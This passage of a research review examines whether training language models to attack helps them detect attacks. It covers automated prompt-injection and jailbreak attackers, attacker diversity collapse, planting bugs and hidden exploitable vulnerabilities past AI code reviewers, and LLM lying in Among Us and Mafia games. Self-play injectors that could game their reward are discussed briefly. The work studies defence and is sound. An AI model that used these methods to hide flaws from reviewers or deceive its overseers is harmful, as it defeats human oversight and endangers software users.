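In a smaller experiment on direct injections, Wallace and colleagues tested whether an ordinary model's attacks are as good for training a defender as those of a model trained to attack. They trained a small GPT-5 model separately against three attackers: a frozen model prompted to attack, a frozen model that could also query the defender, and a model that trained alongside the defender. Training against the third attacker improved the defender fastest and left it the most robust on held-out tests.

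The result agrees with Bao and colleagues' experiment on images and with *AgentSafeEvo*, where an adapting attacker also beat a frozen one. But Wallace and colleagues plot the results without stating the size of the final gap, and their tests probably favoured the defender that faced the trained attacker. They averaged scores on direct-injection benchmarks, apparently the six they later used for GPT-5.6. Four contain attacks from trained attackers, a fifth mixes attacks from trained and frozen attackers, and only TensorTrust's attacks come from human players. A separate score for TensorTrust would better show whether the advantage extends to attacks from other sources.

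The defender's training also affected the attacker. When Wallace and colleagues trained only the attacker, it became good at beating the defender it trained against, but it did worse against other defenders and was more likely to repeat itself.

### How well GPT-5.6 resists attacks

OpenAI included GPT-Red's attacks in GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning. Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out from training one dataset from each kind of task, such as web search, and all tasks in which an agent works on software. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of attacks on every held-out test and 89% on the best. Grading errors made a perfect score impossible on some tests, but the lower scores could still include many successful attacks.

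In another exercise, GPT-Red attacked successive OpenAI models in the competition's scenarios, which were not in the training data. Its success rate fell with each new model and was below 4% against GPT-5.6. However, GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 but had never trained against it, and an attacker trained against it would probably succeed more often. But the exercise left out the safeguards in OpenAI's products, which would make a real attack harder.

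GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack in the competition's dataset. One attack was initially recorded as a success, but a manual check found that this was a grading error. The competitors wrote the attacks in 2025, before GPT-5.6 existed, so they could not adapt them to it.

The largest improvement was against direct injections that imitate the defender's own reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of them and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. The test attacks came from a trained attacker that specialised in this type of injection. GPT-Red also uses this type, so GPT-5.6 had probably trained on many similar attacks.

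OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.1 to put the developer's instructions above the user's and the user's above anything in a tool response, but that training did not include attacks from a strong automated attacker. GPT-5.6 is several versions newer, and OpenAI changed much more than its training against injections. A more capable model might resist some attacks just because it keeps better track of who wrote what.

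The Hacker News (2026) reports a closer comparison, in which GPT-5.6 had a sixth as many failures as GPT-5.5, released four months earlier, on a benchmark that OpenAI describes as its hardest for direct injections. But GPT-5.5 had also trained on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors, as had every production model since GPT-5.2. The drop therefore reflects both a stronger attacker and everything else that changed in those four months. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 also mentions more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated search for universal jailbreaks, which probably contributed little to the injection results but suggests that many safety measures changed at once.

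Wallace and colleagues mention tests for excessive refusal but report no results from them, so GPT-5.6 may also have become more suspicious of harmless material. For example, it might ignore an instruction in a file even when the user asked it to follow that instruction.

### What GPT-Red might have learned about detection

GPT-5.6 seems to recognise some attacks. In several of the paper's examples, it identifies the inserted text as a malicious injection in its reasoning, then continues with the user's task. To treat this as detection, we would need to know how often it also labels harmless text as malicious.

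GPT-5.6 gained this ability through data transfer, by training as a defender on GPT-Red's output. GPT-Red would be a better subject for a test of same-model transfer, because its training gave it the kind of feedback that a forger or spammer learns from. It had access to the defender's response to each draft, perhaps including the point at which the defender began treating the draft as suspicious. Its image attacks had to look natural and often had to preserve the facts the user needed, so it may have learned something about b(x) as well as a(x).

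To test whether learning to generate attacks made GPT-Red better at detecting them, OpenAI could show GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 the same mix of altered and unaltered tool responses and ask each model which ones contain an injection. GPT-5.5 is a natural baseline because GPT-Red started from its weights. The matched control would be a copy of GPT-5.5 trained on GPT-Red's attacks as plain text.

### How attackers lose variety

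If the attacker's skill reaches the defender only as data, the attacker is useful only while it produces varied data. In November 2026, Tava examined why attackers trained by reinforcement learning lose that variety. The attacker, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, and a judge model decided which ones succeeded. Training used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each attack with the others written for the same request:

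A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ,

where r_i is 1 if attack i succeeds and 0 if it fails, and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 results. If four attacks succeed, each of them scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes attacks with positive scores more likely. The formula gives no credit for being different from the other successful attacks.

The first section gave the halfway results for Tava's frozen-defender arm and for the co-trained arm, whose defender trained after every second update to the attacker. A third arm, the half-step arm, was like the co-trained arm but with the attacker's learning rate halved. Diversity is the average distance between attacks on the same request, divided by the same average for the untrained attacker. The distances come from a model that represents texts as points in space. Tava measured the success of every arm's attacker against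 the same untrained defender.

| Arm | Diversity after 12 updates | Diversity after 24 updates | Attacks that succeed after 12 | Attacks that succeed after 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-trained | 0.891 | 0.552 | 50.0% | 83.7% |
| Frozen defender | 0.496 | 0.519 | 61.1% | 67.3% |
| Half-step | 0.995 | 0.705 | 16.3% | 53.4% |

The gap between the first two arms was large at the halfway point but had almost disappeared by the end. An adapting defender delayed the loss of variety by about six updates but did not prevent it. The half-step arm retained more variety, partly because its attacker had learned less. When Tava compared the arms at points where 40 to 60% of attacks succeeded, the half-step arm had less variety than the co-trained one.

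The attacker also abandoned methods that still worked. Near the end of the co-trained run, 83 to 88% of its attacks began with the same four words. Over the last six updates, attacks with that opening succeeded 62% of the time and the others 52%, which was apparently enough of an advantage for one pattern to become dominant.

The first section's formula for reinforcement learning with a penalty suggests why. Tava set the penalty's strength, β, at 0.005. If one pattern succeeds ten percentage points more often than another, training to the formula's optimum would multiply the ratio of the first pattern's frequency to the second's by exp(0.10/0.005), or about 485 million. The actual runs stopped far short of that limit, and GRPO's rescaling of the rewards changes the exact figure, but a penalty this weak does little to preserve alternatives.

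Each arm had only one run, so the differences between arms are uncertain. The co-trained and frozen-defender arms had identical settings for the first two updates, yet their diversity differed by 0.16 after the second. Three earlier runs with an adapting defender had diversity of 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 after 12 updates. The average of those runs and the new one is 0.76, so the frozen-defender arm's shortfall at the halfway point is probably closer to 0.27 than to the 0.40 in the table. Each defender update was also small, at about 12 optimisation steps, and larger updates might have kept the attacks varied for longer.

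Some of the measured loss is due to longer attacks, because longer texts tend to be closer together on this measure. After Tava adjusted for length, the final figures were 0.68, 0.57 and 0.84. But the change in strategy is visible without the distance measure. In Tava's earlier study, requests framed as fiction or hypotheticals rose from 14% of successful attacks in the first three updates to 63% in the last three.

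### Attempts to keep attacks varied

Bullwinkel and colleagues found the same narrowing in June 2026, when they trained an attacker and a defender with separate weights. Their attacker almost always framed its request as part of a thriller or crime novel. They tried two methods that encourage a model to spread its probability over more tokens. The first raised the average distance between attacks from 0.30 to 0.34 but lowered attack success from 84% to 73%, and the new attacks mostly varied the story's setting or the supposed user's profession. The second changed almost nothing. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that developers need to reward a variety of strategies, because more varied wording is not enough.

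The defender's results fit this explanation. Training with the attacker lowered the success rate of HarmBench's harmful requests from 18.8% to 8.1%, and a larger attacker lowered it to 4.7%. On the DAN jailbreaks, which look quite different from the attacker's stories, the success rate fell from 39.3% to 25.7%, and only to 24.0% with the larger attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that the narrow range of practice attacks is the reason, but they did not test this by training a defender against a more varied attacker.

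In *Secure Tug-of-War (SecTOW)*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025) dealt with the problem by stopping training early. They trained a defender that reads images and text, and a separate attacker that writes harmful questions about images. In each of three rounds, the attacker trained against the current defender and then generated new questions. The defender then trained on the questions that succeeded at least half the time, mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones. They stopped training if the variety of the attacker's questions fell by 10%, or if the defender refused 5% of harmless questions.

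The table shows the effect of removing the check on the attacker. JailBreakV-28k and MM-SafetyBench are collections of attacks, and MMMU is a set of ordinary exam questions. The first row shows the defender after short initial training on existing examples.

| Defender | Attack success, JailBreakV-28k | Attack success, MM-SafetyBench | MMMU questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training with the attacker | 12.0% | 42.8% | 0.1% |
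| Full method | 0.6% | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| No check on the attacker | 9.1% | 37.4% | 10.3% |

Without the check, training with the attacker made the defender only slightly safer and much more likely to refuse harmless questions. The attacker still earned high rewards, so its success rate didn't reveal that its data had become nearly useless. This is the clearest evidence that a trained attacker can stop being useful while appearing to improve. However, the result doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because removing the check also let the attacker train for longer, which might have harmed its output in other ways.

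A check like this also depends on how developers measure variety. Dai and colleagues compared the text of the questions with a string-matching tool. In Tava's study, a measure based on shared three-word sequences barely changed while the attacks converged on one pattern, so a rule based only on wording might not stop training in time.

OpenAI trains GPT-Red against many defenders, which encourages it to keep several strategies. Wallace and colleagues judged its attacks to be very diverse, even within the same scenario, but they based that judgment on reading the attacks. Applying Tava's measure to attackers trained against one defender and to attackers trained against several would show how much the additional defenders increase diversity.

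### Attackers that rarely succeed

An attacker can also stop learning because its opponent is too strong. Under GRPO, if all 16 attacks on a request fail, they all score zero and the attacker learns nothing from them. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that when both models started from scratch, the defender dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones. They therefore trained the attacker alone first. On average, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against the finished defender 21.8% of the time with this stage and 32.1% without it, but results varied so much across the three runs that the benefit is uncertain.

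Dai and colleagues began with a preliminary training stage for both models, in which the attacker trained against a weak defender. When they removed this stage for both models and kept total training the same, attack success rose from 0.6% to 9.3% on JailBreakV-28k and from 3.0% to 42.0% on MM-SafetyBench.

This could become a problem for OpenAI's plan. Wallace and colleagues expect each more robust GPT model to provide a better training signal for the next attacker, and that attacker to improve the next model. But if an attacker succeeds 4% of the time, about half of all groups of 16 independent attempts will contain no success (0.96¹⁶ ≈ 0.52). GPT-Red can revise its attacks between queries and train against older, weaker models. It should therefore still find some successes to learn from, but attacks that beat only the older models would be of little use for training the newest one.

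## Planting bugs and finding them in code

A developer who plants a bug in a program can run the program to check that the bug has an effect, and run it again after a repair to check that the effect is gone. This is more reliable than using a judge model to decide whether an attack worked, as Self-RedTeam and several other systems above did, because judge models make mistakes. A failed test shows that a bug is real, but not that it resembles the mistakes programmers make, and a repair can pass every test and still be wrong.

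Most of the research measures repair, which tests only part of detection. A model asked to repair a program has to find the fault, but it doesn't have to tell faulty code from sound code, because the task implies that the program is faulty.

### BugLab and randomly inserted bugs

Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt (2021), in *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair*, trained two networks against each other in a system called BugLab. The first, the selector, takes a working Python function and makes one small change from a fixed list, such as using the wrong variable, swapping two arguments, or replacing an operator or a constant. The second, the detector, has to say where the bug is and how to undo it, or that there is no bug. The objective is

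max over φ, min over θ of E[L(s′, ρ⁻¹)],

where φ and θ are the weights of the selector and the detector, s′ is the altered function, ρ⁻¹ is the change that undoes the bug, and L is the detector's error. For each function, the selector proposes five changes. The detector trains on all five and on the original, so it sees benign code too. The selector then trains to prefer whichever change gave the detector the most trouble.

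Allamanis and colleagues compared this with a selector that picks changes at random, and with a fixed set of a million functions containing random bugs. They tested the detectors on code containing 2,374 real bugs, and on the same code after programmers had fixed them. The table gives the results for one type of network, with the area under the precision-recall curve in the last column.

| Training bugs | Real bugs located and repaired | Fixed code passed as bug-free | Precision-recall area |
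|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of random bugs | 20.0% | 17.8% | 0.087 |
| Fresh random bugs | 21.2% | 47.5% | 0.108 |
| Bugs from the trained selector | 24.2% | 32.9% | 0.160 |

Training the selector added 3.0 points on real bugs and 3.4 points with a second type of network. It made almost no difference on randomly inserted bugs (69.6% against 69.4%). This is good evidence for data transfer, because the control differs only in how the selector chooses its bugs.

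The detector also raised more false alarms after training with the learned selector, wrongly flagging 67% of the fixed functions, compared with 53% after training on fresh random bugs. The larger precision-recall area suggests that it ranked suspicious code better but flagged too much of it. Allamanis and colleagues checked 1,000 warnings that their best model raised in popular Python packages and found that only 19 were real bugs.

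The selector's choices may explain some of the false alarms. Wrong constants made up 12.4% of the bugs it chose but 3.7% of the real ones, and most of the false alarms concerned constants. Some of the changes it chose did not affect what the program did, so the detector learned to report harmless code. Running each altered program could have exposed some of these changes.

The selector had the same architecture as the detector, so its weights could have been used to initialize a detector. Allamanis and colleagues discarded the selector after training.

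### One model that plants and repairs bugs

Newer systems often give both jobs to one language model. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this with a 32-billion-parameter model in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*. As the injector, the model explores a software project, works out how to run its tests, and breaks something by removing code or reversing an old improvement. It then weakens the tests so they no longer reveal the bug. Software checks that the original tests passed before the change and that some fail after it. As the solver, the same model receives the broken project and the missing tests, and tries to make all the tests pass.

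The solver earns 1 for a successful repair and −1 for a failure. If a share s of its attempts succeed, the injector earns

r = 1 − 1.8s, for 0 < s < 1.

The injector's reward is −0.8 if all or none of the solver's attempts succeed, and −1 if the bug fails the checks. With eight attempts, the reward is 0.775 for a bug that the solver repairs once and −0.575 for one that it repairs seven times.

Self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 points on SWE-bench Pro, two collections of real software problems. It also beat training on problems and tests that people had written.

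Wei and colleagues then trained a version of the model only to inject bugs. It still received a higher reward for bugs that were hard to repair, but it was not trained on the repair attempts. It got worse at repairing software. This is the closest of the experiments described so far to a direct test of same-model transfer, and the result is negative.

This result still comes from only one training run, which tested repair rather than detection. The model might have become better at noticing bugs while losing some habits needed to fix them, such as working through a problem until the tests pass. Asking the injection-only model which of two versions of a file contains a bug would help separate the two abilities.

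A version trained only to repair bugs also did worse than self-play. It trained on bugs saved from earlier self-play runs, and Wei and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that these bugs didn't change as the model improved. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether practice at injecting bugs helps. As with Self-RedTeam, a fairer control would train on the self-play model's own bugs in their original order.

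Training the injector to make bugs difficult seems to have mattered little. When Wei and colleagues rewarded it only for producing valid bugs, regardless of the solver's success rate, the results were almost as good. The injector's instructions made a clearer difference. An injector told only to introduce bugs mostly made trivial one-line changes, and its solver improved least. The best results came from telling the injector to remove substantial pieces of code or to reverse past changes.

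### When planted bugs stop resembling real ones

Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) isolated the generator's training more cleanly in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*. They used a 7-billion-parameter model to plant and repair bugs in short Python programs, then tested it on 127 programming tasks, each with four buggy versions. People wrote one version and edited a language model's mistake to make another. The other two were unedited mistakes by two language models.

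Ordinary self-play improved repair at first, but performance later declined, especially on bugs that people had written or edited. The generator's reward depended on whether a bug broke the tests and was suitably hard to fix, so nothing kept its bugs realistic. Choi and colleagues therefore collected 900 reference bugs from the same four sources. They mixed these into the fixer's training and gave the generator an extra reward for changes that resembled them.

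Three of the fixers trained on the reference bugs as well as generated ones. The average repair rate was 27.9% when the generator stayed frozen, 29.5% when it learned to make suitably difficult bugs, and 36.1% when it also learned to make realistic ones. Training the generator on difficulty alone therefore led to only about eight more repairs among the 508 test bugs, and adding realism led to a much larger gain.

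The reference bugs came from the same sources as the test bugs, which probably made the last figure higher than it would be on other bugs. Most of the improvement over ordinary self-play was in repairing bugs made by language models. On human-written bugs, the repair rate rose only from 63.7% to 65.0%, a difference of about two bugs.

Choi and colleagues report that the gains held whether the bug generator and the fixer shared weights or had separate ones. If so, the fixer probably benefits from training on the generator's bugs rather than from anything it learns by planting them.

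Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-growth*, found that most planted bugs taught the fixer nothing. They had a model try to fix 63 planted bugs four times each. It failed every time on 47 and succeeded every time on three, so only 13 produced the mix of successes and failures that GRPO needs. When they ran their own version of Wei and colleagues' method on a different model, its score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 27.7% to 29.1%. Of that 1.4-point gain, 0.5 points came from a preliminary stage in which the model learned from a stronger model's work.

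That is far below the 7.8 points that Wei and colleagues reported on the same benchmark, but Liang and colleagues started from only 101 software problems. Their own system uses separate models to plant and repair bugs, and adds a frozen teacher that demonstrates repairs the student can't yet make. It reached 31.7%, compared with 30.8% for training on a teacher's repairs alone, without self-play.

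Wei and colleagues also argue that this kind of self-play has a built-in limit. Unlike a chess player, who can win only by playing well, a sufficiently capable injector could earn its ideal reward without teaching the solver anything, for example by scrambling the code until repair depends on luck. It could also keep making one narrow kind of bug harder and ignore all the others, another form of diversity collapse. They therefore recommend basing the bugs on varied real code and stopping before the injector drifts far from its original instructions.

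### Vulnerabilities made for training

A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can exploit. Known examples are scarce, so researchers have long trained detectors on artificial vulnerabilities. *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (2020) warns that a model trained on simple artificial patterns will detect only those patterns, which rarely occur in real software.

Later generators insert vulnerabilities into real code, and their output is more useful. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025) reports that a detector trained on real vulnerabilities improved from 76.7% to 87.4% accuracy on a separate benchmark after researchers added 100 model-written examples of each of 25 common types to its training data. The researchers generated these examples by prompting language models rather than training an attacker, which avoids the side effects of fine-tuning a model on insecure code.

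A detector can be highly accurate and still raise many false alarms, because most code is sound. According to *AVIATOR* (2025), harmless functions outnumber vulnerable ones by about 35 to 1 in the training data of PrimeVul, a widely used collection. In one test in *VulScribeR* (2024), increasing the number of generated vulnerabilities from 5,000 to 15,000 raised F1 from 21.5% to 25.6% and precision, the share of alarms that are right, from 13.4% to 16.9%. More generated data helped in 11 of 12 comparisons, but about five in six alarms in this test were still false.

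*Software Vulnerability Detection Using a Lightweight Graph Neural Network* (2026) describes a detector trained on a standard set of artificial vulnerabilities plus varying amounts of real code. The detector performed better on real code when a larger share of its training data was real.

Many of these generators never run the code they alter. *CyberForge* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) checked each planted vulnerability by running it. The altered project must still pass its own tests, and a script that triggers the flaw must work on the altered version but not on the original. Only 1,034 of 16,172 attempts passed. For one of the paper's two methods, a simple single-pass agent produced changes that compiled and passed the project's tests 68% of the time, but none contained a flaw that could be triggered. Without this check, a training set could contain a lot of harmless code labelled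 as vulnerable.

Lbath and colleagues recorded language models repairing these flaws and trained models on the successful attempts. The largest, with 31 billion parameters, repaired 58.0% of a set of real vulnerabilities before training, 72.7% after training on a stronger model's successes, and 64.7% after training on its own. All the models also improved on real vulnerabilities in programming languages absent from the training data.

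Some of this improvement had little to do with understanding vulnerabilities. The 12-billion-parameter model roughly doubled its score because it learned to test its changes. It tested them on 21% of tasks before training and 83% afterwards, but its success rate on the tasks where it tested them stayed the same. The largest model already tested its work, so its gain probably reflects better repairs. Lbath and colleagues did not measure whether any of the models could tell vulnerable code from safe code.

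### CyberDual, where models attack and review

*CyberDual* (Yang, Lee et al., 2026) scored the same models at hiding vulnerabilities and at stopping them. The attacker gets a maintenance task on one of 14 widely used software libraries. It must hide a memory flaw in its changes and write a small program that triggers the flaw. In some rounds it sees only a description of the task, and in others it also sees the developers' real solution. In the hardest rounds for reviewers, it can alter a sequence of 50 to 199 real changes and spread the flaw across several of them.

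A grader first confirms that the trigger crashes the altered library but not the original. A reviewer then examines the changes without seeing the trigger and repairs whatever it thinks is dangerous. The grader runs the trigger again on the reviewed code. If the code still crashes, the attack survives, even if the reviewer rejected the change.

Six models produced 1,088 valid attacks, and three of them also acted as reviewers. Each of those three had 210 opportunities to attack, and refusals and invalid attacks counted as failures. The table gives their attack and review scores, and the share of each model's valid attacks that each reviewer missed. The attack scores and the last three columns are calculated from Yang and colleagues' counts.

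| Model | Attacks caught as reviewer | Attack success | Its attacks missed by Sonnet 5 | Missed by Opus 4.8 | Missed by GPT-6-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85% | 8.6% | 19.3% | 13.8% | 13.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88% | 7.6% | 14.0% | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 91% | 7.3% | 9.1% | 7.3% | 9.6% |

The three models' ranking as reviewers was the reverse of their ranking as attackers. The correlation between the two scores is about −0.95, but with only three models, a reversed ranking would occur by chance one time in six. The attack scores are also very close together. Refusals don't explain the pattern, since Sonnet 5 refused the most and still had the highest attack score.

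A positive correlation would not have shown transfer either, because a more capable model may be better at both jobs without having learned one from the other, as with the good liars in Wright and colleagues' study. How often a model's attacks escape detection also depends on the software that runs it. In the long sequences of changes, 37% of valid attacks by GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, got past Sonnet 5 when GLM ran in one coding tool, compared with 25% in another.

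The last three columns give more direct evidence on whether a model recognises its own kind of attack, and they show no sign that it does. GPT-6-Sol was the best reviewer overall, but it missed 17 of its own attacks, more than Opus 4.8 (13) or Sonnet 5 (16) missed. Both other reviewers also missed fewer of Sonnet 5's attacks than Sonnet 5 did.

The catch rates warrant caution because Yang and colleagues did not measure how often reviewers reject harmless changes. GPT-6-Sol altered the code in about 98% of its reviews, and it may do the same to sound code. When it missed an attack, it had usually changed the wrong part of the code. The ranking also changed on a smaller set of 106 attacks on browser software, where Sonnet 5 caught 88% and GPT-6-Sol caught 80%.

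A reviewer's success seems to depend partly on how carefully it works. Sonnet 5 wrote no test input of its own in 60% of the reviews where it missed an attack, compared with 27% of those where it caught one. But a reviewer is more likely to write a test once it has spotted a possible flaw, so testing may not be why it caught more attacks.

Yang and colleagues propose using the arena for self-play training, but they did not run it. The next reviewer would train on surviving attacks, with untouched changes as benign examples. The arena would also suit the same-model transfer test suggested above for GPT-Red, with an attack-trained model and its original version as the two reviewers.

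## Deception games: lying compared with catching lies

In a hidden-role game, a few players secretly work against the rest and lie to avoid suspicion, while the others try to identify the liars. Researchers can have the same model play both roles and score it on lying and on detecting lies, much as CyberDual scored models as attackers and reviewers of code. The results show that a model can be good at one and poor at the other. But many of the scores depend on who wins, and a player can win without lying well or catching anyone.

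### Ratings from Among Us

In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had language models play a text version of the video game of the same name. Each game has five crewmates and two impostors. Crewmates move between rooms completing tasks, while impostors pretend to do tasks and kill crewmates when nobody is watching. When a player reports a body or calls an emergency meeting, everyone discusses for three rounds and then votes on whom to eject. Crewmates win by finishing all the tasks or ejecting both impostors. Impostors win by killing enough crewmates or surviving until the 50-step limit. The models received the rules but no advice on how to deceive.

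Eighteen models played 2,054 games, and each earned separate ratings as an impostor ("deception") and as a crewmate ("detection"). The ratings use the Elo system from chess, and every model starts at 1500. An impostor's expected chance of winning is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_c − R_i)/400)),

where R_i is the impostor's rating and R_c is the average rating of the crewmates. After the game, the impostor's rating changes by 32(S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. An impostor rated 1600 that faces crewmates averaging 1500 has an expected chance of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64%. It gains about 11.5 points if it wins and loses about 20.5 if it doesn't.

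Models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, generally had much higher deception ratings than the others. Their detection ratings were no better than those of smaller models without this training. Newer models also tended to be better at deception but not at detection. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that frontier progress is improving deception more than detection.

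That counts against the idea that lying and catching lies are a single skill, but it doesn't show the effect of attack training, because the developers were not rewarding these models for deceiving anyone. The models also differ in size, age and much else, so something other than the reinforcement learning may have made them better deceivers.

### What the ratings measure

Team size could explain part of the gap between the two ratings. The seats went to randomly chosen models, so a model usually shared the impostor role with one other model and the crewmate role with four. Suppose a team is as strong as the average of its members, and a model is 100 points better than average in both roles. It adds 50 points to a pair of impostors but only 20 to a crew of five. Because the formula rates each player as if it had faced the other team alone, the model's ratings would settle about 50 points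 above average for deception and 20 for detection, even though it is equally good at both. This effect can't erase a strong trend in detection, but it could easily hide a weak one.

Crewmates can also win by finishing their tasks, without detecting anything. In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) built MineAmongUs, a 3D version of the game inside Minecraft for models that read both images and text. In one set of 192 matches, crewmates won 105, 98 by finishing tasks and seven by voting out the impostors.

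Ahn and colleagues also showed that a crewmate's win rate can rise while its detection gets worse. They fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on records of games that crewmates had won. Against impostors played by the original model, the crew's win rate rose from 25% to 56%, but the share of impostors it ejected fell from 44% to 25%. In games against impostors played by a 27-billion-parameter model, training only on correct votes against impostors raised both the share ejected, from 19% to 38%, and the win rate, from 13% to 25%. Each figure comes from only 16 games, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain.

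An impostor's win rate is an imperfect measure of its skill at lying, too. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, analysed 1,100 text games in which Llama 3.2 played every seat. Impostors mostly made vague or hedged statements and seldom told outright lies. They deceived more when under suspicion, but the extra deception rarely helped them win. The study used only one model, so it can't compare skills across models, but it suggests that many impostor wins depended on something other than what the impostors said. In MineAmongUs, the behaviour most closely associated with impostor wins was making sure no witness was nearby before killing.

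Longer reasoning does not always help a model win as the deceiver. When Ahn and colleagues had GPT-5-mini reason for longer as an impostor, its win rate fell from 58% to 21%. It kept postponing kills to wait for perfect conditions, and the crewmates finished their tasks in the meantime.

### Scoring the two skills separately

Mini-Mafia, a simpler game that Costa and Vicente designed in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025), removes most of these problems. Three players remain after the first night: a mafioso, a detective who knows who the mafioso is, and a villager who doesn't know either one's role. They talk for two rounds and then vote on whom to arrest. The mafioso and the detective usually accuse each other, so the villager's vote decides the game. The villager has no tasks to finish and no teammates who can make up for a bad vote. It also can't do well by suspecting everyone, because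 one of the other two players is always innocent.

Costa and Vicente model the mafioso's chance of winning, p, as

log(p / (1 − p)) = v(m − d),

where m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at getting the truth across, and v is how strongly the villager responds to the difference. If the detective is one unit more convincing than the mafioso, the mafioso wins 27% of games when v is 1 and 12% when v is 2. When v is 0, the villager is guessing and the mafioso wins half the time, however badly it lies. A model has its own value of m and its own value of v, and nothing in the formula ties them together.

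Ten models played each role in 500 games, with the same five models taking turns in the other seats. The table gives the share of games that each model won as the liar and as the villager, calculated from Costa and Vicente's win counts.

| Model | Won as mafioso | Won as villager |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 39.8% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37.2% | 71.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35.6% | 54.4% |
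| Grok 3 Mini | 35.4% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 32.6% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 28.4% | 57.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.6% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 25.2% | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.0% | 57.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 56.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 Mini were almost equally successful liars, yet Grok was the best villager of the ten models and Sonnet the worst. This is the clearest evidence that models with similar skill at lying can differ widely in skill at catching lies. In one of the published games, Sonnet distrusted a detective who named the mafioso immediately, because the claim seemed too bold to make so early. Its weakness may have been failing to believe the truth, which hurts a villager as much as believing a lie.

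Across all ten models, though, better liars tended to be better villagers, with a correlation of 0.63. Ahn and colleagues found a similar correlation, 0.71, between 12 models' win rates as impostors and as crewmates. In their matches, one model played both impostors and another played the whole crew, which avoids the teammate problem, although the crews probably still won mostly by finishing tasks. Ahn and colleagues present their correlation as a challenge to Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's finding that Llama 3.3 did better as an impostor and the smaller Phi-4 did better as a crewmate.

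Both correlations are imprecise because so few models were tested. The 95% intervals run from about 0 to 0.9 for Mini-Mafia and from about 0.2 to 0.9 for MineAmongUs. Costa and Vicente found that the ranking of liars changed a good deal when they shortened the instructions (the correlation between the two sets of scores was about 0.5). The correlations for both games are compatible with the 0.47 that Wright and colleagues found in people. None of these three correlations shows that learning one skill improves the other.

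Other researchers score lies directly instead of counting wins. In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) had models play Werewolf, a game much like Mafia. Each speaker labelled its own statements as honest or deceptive, and the other players judged them. They argue that models deceive convincingly but detect deception poorly, and report that the players' judgments were right 52% of the time. When players called a statement deceptive, they were right 71 to 73% of the time, but flagging statements at random would have been right nearly as often, because speakers labelled 69% of all statements deceptive.

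Players did poorly at telling the roles apart. On average, 60% of listeners flagged a werewolf's statement as deceptive, and 62% flagged a statement by the Seer, an honest player who secretly learns others' roles. The paper's summary gives 31% as the share of werewolves' turns that were deceptive, but its table of results implies 76%. The paper also doesn't compare models, so it can't show whether models that are better at lying are also better at detecting lies.

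*LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) has a better design for comparing lying with catching lies. It scored 12 models separately on willingness to betray their team, skill at deceiving and accuracy when accusing others, in settings such as hospital resource allocation and loan applications. All 12 were willing to lie. Comparing each model's deception skill with its accusation accuracy would avoid the problem of crewmates who win by doing chores instead of catching liars.

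A model that fails to catch other players' lies may still show signs of its own lies in its activations. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained probes on Phi-4's activations, using examples of honesty and dishonesty from outside the game. When Phi-4 then played Among Us, one probe identified its deceptive actions with an AUROC of 0.99. This may be partly because the instructions tell each player whether it is an impostor, so the probe could be detecting the role rather than the deception. The probe also relies on the liar's activations, which a crewmate can't see. Running the same probe while Phi-4 reads another player's lies would show whether the model uses similar internal features to lie and to recognise lying.

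### Training a model to find the impostor

There is some evidence of transfer in the opposite direction, from recognising to producing. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model as a crewmate in a simplified Among Us with four crewmates and one impostor. After each discussion message, the software prompts every living crewmate for the vote it would cast and records the probabilities, so the researchers could train two skills separately.

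They call the first skill listening. The crewmate learns to give the true impostor, q, a high probability, by minimising

L = −log π(q | τ),

where τ is everything it has seen and heard so far. This is ordinary detection training with the correct answer as the label. On its own, it raised the model's accuracy at identifying the impostor from 20% to 62%.

The second skill is speaking. Each crewmate assigns the true impostor some probability of being the impostor, and a speaking crewmate's reward is the change in the sum of these probabilities after its message. If three crewmates each move from 30% to 50%, the sum rises from 0.9 to 1.5 and the speaker earns 0.6.

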